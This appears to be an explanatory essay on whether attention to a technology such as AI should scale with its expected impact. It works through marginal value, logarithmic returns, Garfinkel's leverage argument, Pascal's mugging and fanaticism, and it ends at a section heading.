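# Should attention to a technology scale with its expected impact? Opportunity cost and prioritisation under uncertainty about AI

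## What it means to give a technology the attention it deserves

Governments, charities and private people can't follow every subject, so they have to decide how much time and money to give each one. This is unusually hard for new technologies, because nobody knows at the start how much they will matter. Electricity changed nearly every household and factory, while many inventions that looked just as promising at the time became minor products. One simple proposal is that attention should be proportional to a technology's expected impact, so that a technology that matters ten times as much as another, averaged over the ways things could go, gets ten times the attention. Whether that is right is a question in economics and ethics, and much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

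Suppose a ministry has ten analysts, all working on flood defences. A new technology appears that might reorganise the whole economy within twenty years, or might prove useful in a few factories. The minister can move analysts onto it, but each analyst who moves stops working on floods. Someone with five free hours a week has the same problem on a smaller scale, since reading about AI for an evening leaves less time to coach the local football team.

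Attention, in this debate, covers time, money, research effort and space on the political agenda. The ministry pays its analysts' salaries whatever they work on, but when they study the technology, it gives up the flood work they could have done instead. Economists call this the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the same attention. The idea is older than the term. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, quote the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that attention "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". More money can relax only some of the limits on attention. The ministry could hire an eleventh analyst, but it can't hire a second minister, so big decisions have to wait until the minister has time for them.

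### Simon on scarce attention

In a 1971 talk on the design of organisations, the economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of why attention is scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints a passage in which Simon's neighbours buy their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood ends up with many rabbits and therefore little lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this view, most of the cost of a newspaper is the time people spend reading it.

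*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's story of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever world events were lively. The office replaced them with much higher-capacity line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the people who had to read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could get through the larger pile. Simon's test for a new information system, quoted in *Information and Attention*, is how much information it allows other people to ignore. By that test, an analyst who reads everything about a new technology and sends the minister one page a quarter does better than one who forwards forty articles a week, however important the technology is.

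Simon's argument establishes that somebody has to ration attention, and that more information about a technology can make the rationing worse. It doesn't say what the ration should be. (Economists have since built formal models of that problem under the name of rational inattention.)

### Watching, understanding and preparing

"Paying attention" to a technology can mean several things that require very different amounts of resources. In 1971, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, speaking alongside Simon, complained that attention is more than a spotlight. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch broke it into a series of operations: recognising roughly what to look for, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying the response out, and learning from the result. For a technology whose importance is uncertain, these operations fall fairly naturally into monitoring, research and preparation.

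Monitoring means following a development in order to notice when action is needed. The ministry might have one analyst spend a day a month on it, and the person with five free hours might read a newsletter. Monitoring takes little time and can start as soon as anyone has heard of the technology, but it is useful only if somebody later acts differently because of it.

Research to understand the technology covers what it could do, whom it would affect and which measures would help. This might occupy two analysts for a year. It can improve decisions the ministry has to make anyway, well before anything dramatic happens, but the results become outdated if the technology develops in a direction the analysts did not foresee.

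Preparation means changing something in the world, such as by passing a law, training staff, filling a warehouse or negotiating a treaty. Once the technology's effects have begun, "intervention" is the better word. Preparation is usually more expensive and harder to undo than monitoring or research, and much of it is useful only if the technology turns out to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why some preparation should wait until after monitoring and research, and some should not. It considers an extreme case in which AI takes over research work and produces a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If that is coming soon, people who search for new drugs by hand today gain little, because AI will soon far outdo them. But treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and faster machines may not shorten the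 negotiations much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also hold that much preparation wastes little if it turns out not to be needed, such as a commitment to adopt a safety measure only if a test reveals some dangerous capability. They compare waiting for certainty to waiting to buy home insurance until there is smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison works for conditional commitments, where most of the work is designing and running the test. It works less well for a new agency, which would take staff away from other work. Insurers also know roughly how often houses burn down, while nobody knows how likely an unprecedented event is.

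Attention takes several forms, and a technology can deserve a different amount of each. For example, it may deserve steady monitoring, a little research and no preparation for now. But if preparation would take ten years, it may be worth starting while the technology's effects are still in doubt.

### Three rules for dividing attention

People who say that a technology "deserves more attention because it could be huge" may have any of three rules in mind:

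- **The size rule.** Attention should follow the size of the largest possible impact.
- **The expected-impact rule.** Attention should follow expected impact, which is the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability, then summed.
- **The marginal-value rule.** Attention should go wherever one more unit of it does the most good, given what people already spend there, until the last hour on each subject does equal good.

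A made-up example for the ministry shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose floods are certain to put 100 units of value at stake. The technology has a 10% chance of putting 900 units at stake and a 90% chance of putting 10, so its expected impact is 90 + 9 = 99 units, practically the same as for floods. The good that analysts can do on either subject is separate from the value at stake. Suppose the first analyst on the technology adds 12 units of good in expectation, the second 6, the third 3, the fourth 1 and any others nothing, because so little is known that they run out of useful things to do. Flood work is better understood. The first analyst adds 9 units, the second 8, the third 7, and so on, falling by one each time.

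| Rule | Analysts on the technology | Analysts on floods | Total good done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Expected impact | 5 | 5 | 57 |
| Marginal value | 3 | 7 | 63 |

With three analysts on the technology and seven on floods, the last analyst on each subject adds 3 units, so moving anyone from one to the other would not help. Floods get more than twice the staff even though the two subjects matter equally in expectation. This result depends entirely on the assumed returns. If another agency already employed six flood analysts, the ministry's own first flood analyst would add 3 units instead of 9. The ministry would then do best to put four analysts on the technology, three on floods, and the remaining three on another subject. Writers on prioritisation call the two factors that changed the answer tractability, which is how much of a problem a given proportional increase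 in effort solves, and neglectedness, which is how little effort the problem already receives.

Hardly anyone defends the size rule outright, but it is useful for finding candidates. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to make risks from advanced AI a priority, and recommended asking of any cause "What's the highest imaginable impact here?" He also argued that the relevant kind of AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and said this estimate was important to ranking the cause as highly as he did. Without some such estimate, the size rule soon fails, because one can imagine enormous consequences from almost anything.

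The case for the marginal-value rule is close to arithmetic. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, an explainer from the movement that tries to find the uses of time and money that do the most good, gives the example of 1,000 people who have each contributed 10 units of value to an area where one more person would add 5. A newcomer deciding whether to join should use the 5, not the average of 10. The area that should receive the most resources in total can therefore be a poor place to send the next person if many people already work there. The rule has an exception when returns rise as people are added. Two analysts may manage something that neither could do alone, and the ministry then has to compare whole plans, because a split that equalises the margins might be the worst one available.

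Some grantmakers try to follow the rule. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy set out to "equalize marginal philanthropic returns" across its work on global health and wellbeing. Staff translated benefits such as fewer early deaths, less illness and higher incomes into a single unit where they could, and moved money whenever the next dollar would do more good in another area. This is hard even for problems where researchers can often measure what a grant achieves. For a technology that may or may not transform the economy, nobody has the figures that the ministry example assumed. Using expected impact as a stand-in for those figures is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The question is when it is a good stand-in, and how badly it misleads when it isn't.

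80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion and spending to reduce the chance of worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as warming above 6°C. If one accepts those odds, a spending gap of more than 160 to 1 is hard to reconcile with the expected-impact rule. The gap is weaker evidence about the marginal-value rule, because much climate finance goes to projects such as wind farms from which investors expect a return, and total spending doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve.

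### Transformative AI

The AI for which people make the largest claims goes by the name of transformative AI. Karnofsky defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which any of the following would satisfy:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a change of this size.
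- AI that could do, unaided and for about what a human costs, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages.
- AI technology that drives such a change directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The definition concerns effects on the world and doesn't require consciousness or the full range of human abilities that people usually mean by "artificial general intelligence". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 Simon had already discussed machines able to take over any human function in an organisation, and had treated their impact in purely economic terms.

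Not everyone uses the term "transformative AI" so strictly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), found that some writers meant a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note to address the confusion, stressing that it meant an extremely large change compared with what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". An electricity-sized change is smaller and more likely than one on the scale of the industrial revolution, so multiplying the probability of the first by the size of the second greatly overstates the expected impact. The mistake is easy to make when both go by the same name.

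As of late 2026, large effects from AI are no longer a remote possibility, but informed people still disagree about how large they will be, how soon they will come, and what extra attention would achieve. The effect of extra attention depends on where it goes. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars to build more capable systems, while probably around 1,000 people work on keeping such systems under control and in line with human intentions. Another thousand people would roughly double the number doing that safety work, but would add very little to the resources already devoted to building more capable systems.

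Several kinds of evidence bear on these disagreements. Theoretical arguments about marginal value, tiny probabilities, timing and the effort of monitoring can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. Economic models assign numbers to those assumptions, many of them guesses. Forecasts and surveys supply probabilities for events with no close precedent. The early histories of nuclear fission, nanotechnology and quantum computing are real cases in which people had to decide before they knew how the technology would turn out, but there are few such cases, and hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Experiments and data on how people divide their attention can test the ministry example's assumption that attention to one subject always takes attention from another.

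## When attention should rise in step with importance

Nobody knows how much good each further analyst would do on a new technology, so the usual approach is to estimate three simpler quantities and multiply them. If returns fall at one particular rate, this method supports the expected-impact rule that attention should be proportional to importance. At other rates, the rule can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

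### The three factors

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three quantities are ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person or dollar

When one multiplies them, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in effort" both cancel. What remains is good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value that the ministry needed. (80,000 Hours calls the first two factors scale and solvability, and credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving.)

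Suppose that 200 people work on a problem, that solving all of it would do 1 million units of good, and that a 1% increase in effort would solve 0.1% of it. One more person would increase effort by 0.5%, which would solve 0.05% of the problem and do 500 units of good. If 2,000 people already worked on it and the other figures stayed the same, one more person would do 50 units of good.

Neglectedness is usually the easiest of the three to measure, and it varies enormously between problems. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for tackling factory farming, so an extra dollar increases factory farming spending by a proportion at least 3,000 times larger. But a field may be small because capable people looked at it and found little they could do. For example, ageing lies behind almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few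 institutes work directly on its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page goes further and says, with deliberate exaggeration, that the concept of neglectedness has been "a disaster". The contributor argues that the effort already going into a problem is only a clue to how tractable it is at the current margin, and that people should assess that tractability directly. This seems right for anyone who knows a field well enough to say what the next ten people would do there, but for a technology that nobody understands yet, the number of people already working on it may be the best clue available.

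### How fast returns fall

If x people work on a problem, one more increases the effort by a fraction 1/x, so that person does good equal to importance times tractability, divided by x. Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning that tractability stays the same however many people join and every doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. For an extra person to do the same good on every problem, x must then be proportional to importance times tractability. Among equally tractable problems, attention should therefore be proportional to importance.

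Other rates of decline need a more general formula. Let the marginal value of effort on a problem be V/x^η. Here x is the effort that the problem gets, V is the expected value of the first unit of effort, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how fast returns fall. With a fixed budget and two problems, the margins are equal when

V₁/x₁^η = V₂/x₂^η, which gives x₁/x₂ = (V₁/V₂)^(1/η).

Effort should be proportional to V to the power 1/η. Take two equally tractable technologies, one of them 100 times as important as the other:

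| η | Effect of doubling effort on marginal value | Best ratio of effort | Share of budget for the lesser technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Falls to a quarter | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | Falls to a half | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | Falls to about 71% | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |

When returns fall fast, useful work on the technology with the greater expected impact soon runs short, and the other technology gets a fair amount of attention. Nearly all the attention goes to the first technology when returns fall slowly, because further work on it remains worthwhile. Anyone who says that attention should rise in step with expected impact is assuming, probably without noticing, that η is 1.

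Estimates of η vary. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 to model returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell, though it usually treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic. At 0.375, the best ratio for the two technologies would be more than 200,000 to 1.

The formula can't hold all the way down to zero effort. As a commenter on the post pointed out, if η is 1 or more, it implies that the first work anyone does on a problem produces infinite value. The formula also gives every problem some share of effort. For a ministry with ten analysts, a 0.01% share is less than two hours' work a year, which is too little to be useful.

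The x in the formula is everybody's effort, so an individual shouldn't divide their own time in the ideal ratio. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the ideal ratio is 100 to 1, but the world spends only five times as much effort on the greater technology as on the lesser. An extra hour on the greater one then does 20 times as much good, so someone with five free hours a week should spend all five on it. A difference in values has a similar effect. If society already divides its effort according to what it values, a person who cares ten times as much as average about future generations will do about ten times as much good, by their own values, with an hour spent on them.

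### Problems of unknown difficulty

The main theoretical reason to expect η to be near 1 comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 paper *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper starts with a problem that is completely solved once people have spent a certain amount on it, and not even partly solved before then. Nobody knows that amount, even to within a factor of ten. Economical fusion power is a problem of this kind, but giving every child a laptop isn't, because we can work out roughly what it would cost.

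When we know this little about how much money a problem needs, it is reasonable to treat each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose the sum needed is between $1 million and $1 billion. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. Going from $500 million to $1 billion therefore adds the same 10% chance of success as going from $1 million to $2 million, but costs 500 times as much.

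In general, if the sum required lies between a and b, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/a)/ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next dollar succeeds is the derivative of this, 1/(z × ln(b/a)), which is inversely proportional to z, so η is 1. People who have spent z without success know that the problem is at least that hard, so their chance per extra dollar is higher, at 1/(z × ln(b/z)).

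In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that guesses about difficulty then matter less than one might think. Someone who believes that success could take up to 100 times the effort so far divides by ln 100, which is 4.6. Someone who believes it could take up to 10,000 times divides by 9.2. They disagree a hundredfold about the upper limit but only twofold about the value of the next dollar, whereas a hundredfold disagreement about importance would change that value a hundredfold. This supports the expected-impact rule, but only for problems that might turn out to be easy. Problems such as building a perpetual motion machine deserve no funding, because the value of the next dollar is also multiplied by the chance that a solution exists at all.

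The same essay also derives proportionality by comparing research with saving the money. Let B be the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, z the total spent so far, and k the tractability. A dollar of research today is worth kB/z, and a dollar saved for a year earns the interest rate, i. A sole funder should therefore keep spending until z = kB/i, so doubling the benefit doubles the right amount to spend. With interest at 3% and k at 1/15 (roughly an even chance of success before spending reaches a thousand times today's total), that amount is about twice B.

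Cotton-Barratt also applied a version of the model to fusion. The inputs were $5 billion of research a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort had grown a hundredfold. The result was an estimated $22 of benefit per dollar. Each input is a guess, and Cotton-Barratt took the result only as a sign that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile.

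Most technologies raise many problems. Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field should show roughly logarithmic returns too, provided that its problems range smoothly over several orders of magnitude in difficulty, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each order of magnitude then contains about the same number of problems, so every doubling of effort yields roughly the same benefit. If people know how much each problem matters but not how hard it is, Cotton-Barratt conjectured, they should work on all of them at once, with effort on each proportional to its benefit. This is almost exactly the rule that attention should scale with expected impact, but no essay in this series proves it.

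Some data are consistent with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed the same pattern. Neither case is strong evidence, because a field can slow down for other reasons, such as stricter rules on testing medicines.

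A finding by Roland Wagner-Döbler fits the expected-impact rule less well. The study compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. A square root corresponds to an η of 0.5, the bottom row of the table. Counting first-rate researchers is only a rough measure of progress, but the technologies whose importance is most in doubt are mostly young. If their returns fall this slowly, the more important ones should get far more than a proportional share of attention.

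The argument from ignorance also fails when people know some of the costs. If a problem requires a large, predictable piece of work, any effort too small to cover it achieves almost nothing. In a new pandemic, for instance, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million hardly changes the chance of ending it, because making and delivering billions of doses costs vastly more. A small proportional share of attention would be wasted on such a problem. 80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns like these are more common inside single organisations than across whole problem areas.

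Good projects can also run out. If the technology in the ministry example had been ten times as important, each of the first four analysts would have done ten times as much good, but a fifth would still have added nothing.

### Large effects that nobody can steer

V measures the good that effort can do, and a technology can have huge effects that nobody has much chance to improve. Ben Garfinkel used this point against a common argument for working on AI in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London. The argument is that people should work on AI because the long-term future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will probably be among the technologies that change it most. Garfinkel accepted most of the premises but denied that the conclusion follows.

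Electricity, steel and the steam engine transformed the world, but it is hard to say what an individual could have done early in their development to make a lasting and foreseeable difference. Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people living today. It isn't clear that he could have done very much. He lacked leverage, which requires "something that could go one way or the other" and a result that will last and be foreseeably good or bad.

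Garfinkel's standard is demanding because it counts only effects that persist into the far future. From 1833, Parliament limited the hours that children could work in textile mills. The people who campaigned for those limits had some influence over how industrialisation went, even if nobody can trace the effect to the present day. How much leverage a technology offers therefore depends partly on how long an effect must last to count.

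The formula multiplies V by leverage, the share of a technology's effects that people can foreseeably change. If one technology has 100 times the effects of another, but people can foreseeably change only 1% of its effects and all of the other's, the two deserve equal attention.

Garfinkel then considered three possible sources of leverage and had doubts about each. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but a mid-sized war might have little effect on the distant future. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past decisions have lasted for centuries, and people at the time could rarely have told which choices would turn out well. AI systems might cause a catastrophic accident, but in 2018 the published case for this relied heavily on abstract concepts and toy examples, and most of it predated recent methods of building AI.

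Readers of the transcript replied that AI differs from the steam engine in relevant ways. One wrote that an AI accident might kill everybody, which was never true of industrialisation, and that safety research could make this less likely. Another observed that a wheel has only one workable shape, whereas many kinds of AI system might become powerful, so early choices could affect which of them people end up with. The second reply shows that there is something to choose, but to have leverage, people would also need to know which kind is better, and their choice would have to last.

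Despite all this, Garfinkel concluded that AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". He reasoned that no other cause had a decisive argument either, and that AI offered at least some plausible ways to make a lasting difference. Probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on it with the very long term in mind, so x in the formula was small enough to make up for a doubtful V.

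### A more crowded field

By 2026, x was much larger. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. The two counts don't cover quite the same work, but growth from 100 people in 2018 to 3,000 in 2026 would make the field thirty times as crowded. With logarithmic returns and an unchanged V, one more person would then do a thirtieth as much good as a newcomer did in 2018. With the square-root returns of a young field, they would do between a fifth and a sixth as much.

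V has probably risen too. Greater confidence that AI matters can't explain much of the rise, because Garfinkel already thought it very likely that AI would be one of the most transformative technologies, so that probability had little room to grow. Most of any increase would have to come from leverage. When a questioner suggested that AI was different because it could solve problems itself, Garfinkel agreed that humans might eventually hand over control for good, but doubted that people today could do much about a handover that took a thousand years. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and 80,000 Hours finds it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that AI will compete with people at most economically valuable thinking within a decade. A change that close is easier to influence than one many centuries away, but nobody knows whether it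 is thirty times easier than it looked in 2018.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* lists several reasons to doubt that they should. Strong economic and strategic pressures drive the development of AI, and a small group of altruists may not be able to shift it. So many people now pay attention to AI that one more may add little. It is also unclear which measures would help. Even research that makes AI systems better at doing what users intend could make them more useful to people with bad intentions.

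Uncertainty about whether a measure does good or harm is the most serious of these doubts. Crowding only reduces the value of the next person's work, but this uncertainty can bring a measure's expected value close to zero, however few people are working on it.

The usual reply to the point about crowding is that most of the attention goes elsewhere. 80,000 Hours argues that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate, but it also names three subjects that remain highly neglected: the possible suffering of artificial minds, cooperative AI (how to get AI systems to work together instead of fighting), and safety work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes.

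But narrowing the subject reduces the stakes as well as the number of people working on it, and 80,000 Hours warns against measuring importance for one definition of a problem and neglectedness for another. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 people, or 1%, work on one of these subjects, and returns are logarithmic. If the subject accounts for 5% of the good the whole field could do, a newcomer does five times as much good there as in the field on average. If it accounts for 0.2%, the newcomer does a fifth as much, even though few others work on it.

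## Small probabilities of very large effects

In the formula for dividing effort, V is an expected value. It can be large because a big effect is likely, or because an unlikely effect would be enormous. The simplest argument for early attention relies on enormous but unlikely effects. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) apply this argument to the future of humanity in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

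With that many people at stake, even a tiny change in the probability of catastrophe matters a lot. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each. They also suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI by 0.001 percentage points. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best global health charities save about four lives for that money.

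This arithmetic sets no lower limit on the probability. Halving the probability and doubling the stakes leaves the expected impact unchanged, however many times one does it.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation for very large numbers, even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion layers. Almost nobody would believe the stranger, but it is hard to justify a probability of exactly zero, and a short phrase can name a number large enough to outweigh any sensible penalty for implausibility. Even if the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 gives a number of practically the same size,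 so someone who maximises expected value should apparently pay.

Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. A person would dismiss the threat, but he worried that an AI that strictly followed the rule of maximising expected value might let such threats override everything else.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal back many times over if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal at first gives a good answer, which is that a promise to return 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise to return 100. If the probability of repayment falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, the mugger can't make his offer more attractive by promising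 more.

The mugger overcomes this by claiming to have powers that could deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected net gain is 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with the long-term future of humanity, which almost any everyday action has some tiny chance of affecting. This version is closer to real disputes about priorities, where anyone who favours a technology can claim that it might decide the fate of trillions of people. They seem to need less evidence as the number of people they cite grows.

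### Fifty thousand small trades

The obvious response is to disregard very small probabilities, however large the possible effect. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this can mean turning down a trade that looks very favourable. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks favourable because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, so the holder will almost certainly die that night.

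Any theory of how to value risky options has to accept at least one of these:

- **Recklessness.** However good a certain benefit is, and however tiny a probability, there is some finite prize for which the tiny chance is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitive preferences.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

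Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave intransitivity to other writers. The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so extra years near the limit add almost nothing. But then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have trivial value merely because a great many good things had already happened in remote galaxies.

They argue against timidity with another chain of steps. One plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second plan is plainly better: it would save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where the first would succeed, and 999 in the other 1%. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one, which also seems plainly better. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory might rank this plan no higher than the original, even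 though every step towards it was an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness also leads to trouble, because it requires preferring the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. In some possible cases, this would mean making very strange decisions.

### Fanaticism or a cut-off

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good can outweigh any certain modest good. Its main example is a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. Fanaticism favours the research, even though it has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives.

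Wilkinson admits that this looks absurd, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down attractive trades like the devil's or rank options inconsistently. Their rankings can also depend on events their choices don't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind two of the leading arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, although narrower versions support it.

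The main objection is that the conclusion is hard to believe. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about probability. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that better intuitions would favour the research. A fanatic also has no principled way to refuse the mugger, except by finding an even more speculative use for the money.

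The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended a cut-off, below which one treats a probability as zero. The idea goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. (According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a version that sets the cut-off below every outcome in any gamble with finitely many outcomes, so it wouldn't stop the mugger.)

Beckstead and Thomas's main objection to a cut-off is that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years clearly counts if it is treated as one outcome with a probability of 50%. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cut-off, and applying the rule to these would mean ignoring them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix: rank outcomes from worst to best and ignore the most extreme ones at each end,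 except to break ties. This solves the description problem but is still a form of timidity.

I don't think this argument is settled, but a ministry doesn't need to wait until it is, because many of the probabilities that matter in practice are much larger than the very small ones it concerns.

### Chances of 1% or 10%

Insuring a home against a fire that will probably never happen is not considered fanatical. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives an example with a much smaller probability. Driving 500 miles, or cycling 35, carries about a one in a million risk of death, and wearing a seat belt or a helmet to reduce that risk seems sensible. Karnofsky's 10% estimate for transformative AI was 100,000 times higher, as was the "ten per cent" that the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. A cut-off for tiny probabilities therefore gives no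 reason to ignore a technology at such odds.

But even if a technology has a 10% chance of mattering, the chance that one's own work on it will change anything may be much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI, which is ten times the risk on the 500-mile drive. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation would have a one in ten billion chance. The closest everyday comparison they find is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people do it for that reason. They conclude that the worry about fanaticism may have some force for individual donors but has little for society as a whole.

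This combination is awkward because 100,000 donors who give $10,000 each make up the $1 billion. If each ignores a one in ten billion chance, nobody gives, and together they pass up a chance they all agree is worth taking. Voters in a large election face a similar problem. Anyone who wants a cut-off would do better to apply it to the whole effort than to each person's share. That helps a donor to an established research programme, but not a lone inventor whose entire project has a one in ten billion chance of mattering.

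### Estimates that are mostly noise

In a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Karnofsky made a more practical objection. A rough estimate is only weak evidence about how much good something does, so we should combine it with what we already know about similar projects. Suppose such projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the new estimate is x, with a standard error of e. The adjusted value is an average of m and x in which the more precise figure gets more weight:

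adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Let m and s both be 1. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 1.01 ÷ 1.0001, or about 1.01. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 11 ÷ 2, or 5.5. At face value the first project is ten times as good as the second, but after the adjustment it is less than a fifth as good.

If the error grows in proportion to the mugger's promise, this formula reduces a promise of 10 to 1.09 and a promise of 1,000 to 1.001, so exaggerating makes the offer slightly less attractive.

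The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which treats a project 100 times better than average as practically impossible. The value of different projects often varies by factors of ten or more, and then a logarithmic scale makes more sense. If a typical project is worth 1, and both the spread of projects and the error in the estimate are about a factor of ten, an estimate of 100 shrinks only to 10. We have no good record of how much good early attention to past technologies did, so we can't easily tell which curve is right. Karnofsky wanted the case for work on extreme risks to rest on more than multiplying a tiny chance by a vast payoff, but he didn't mean to rule such work out.

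Choosing among many estimates adds a problem that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10, and someone estimates each one without bias but with a standard error of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 17.7, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed. The curse is worst when some estimates are much vaguer than others, because the vaguest are the most likely to be highest. A list of the technologies that could matter most will therefore tend to include many that people know little about. The remedy is to shrink each estimate before comparing them.

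### Strong longtermism and Thorstad's reply

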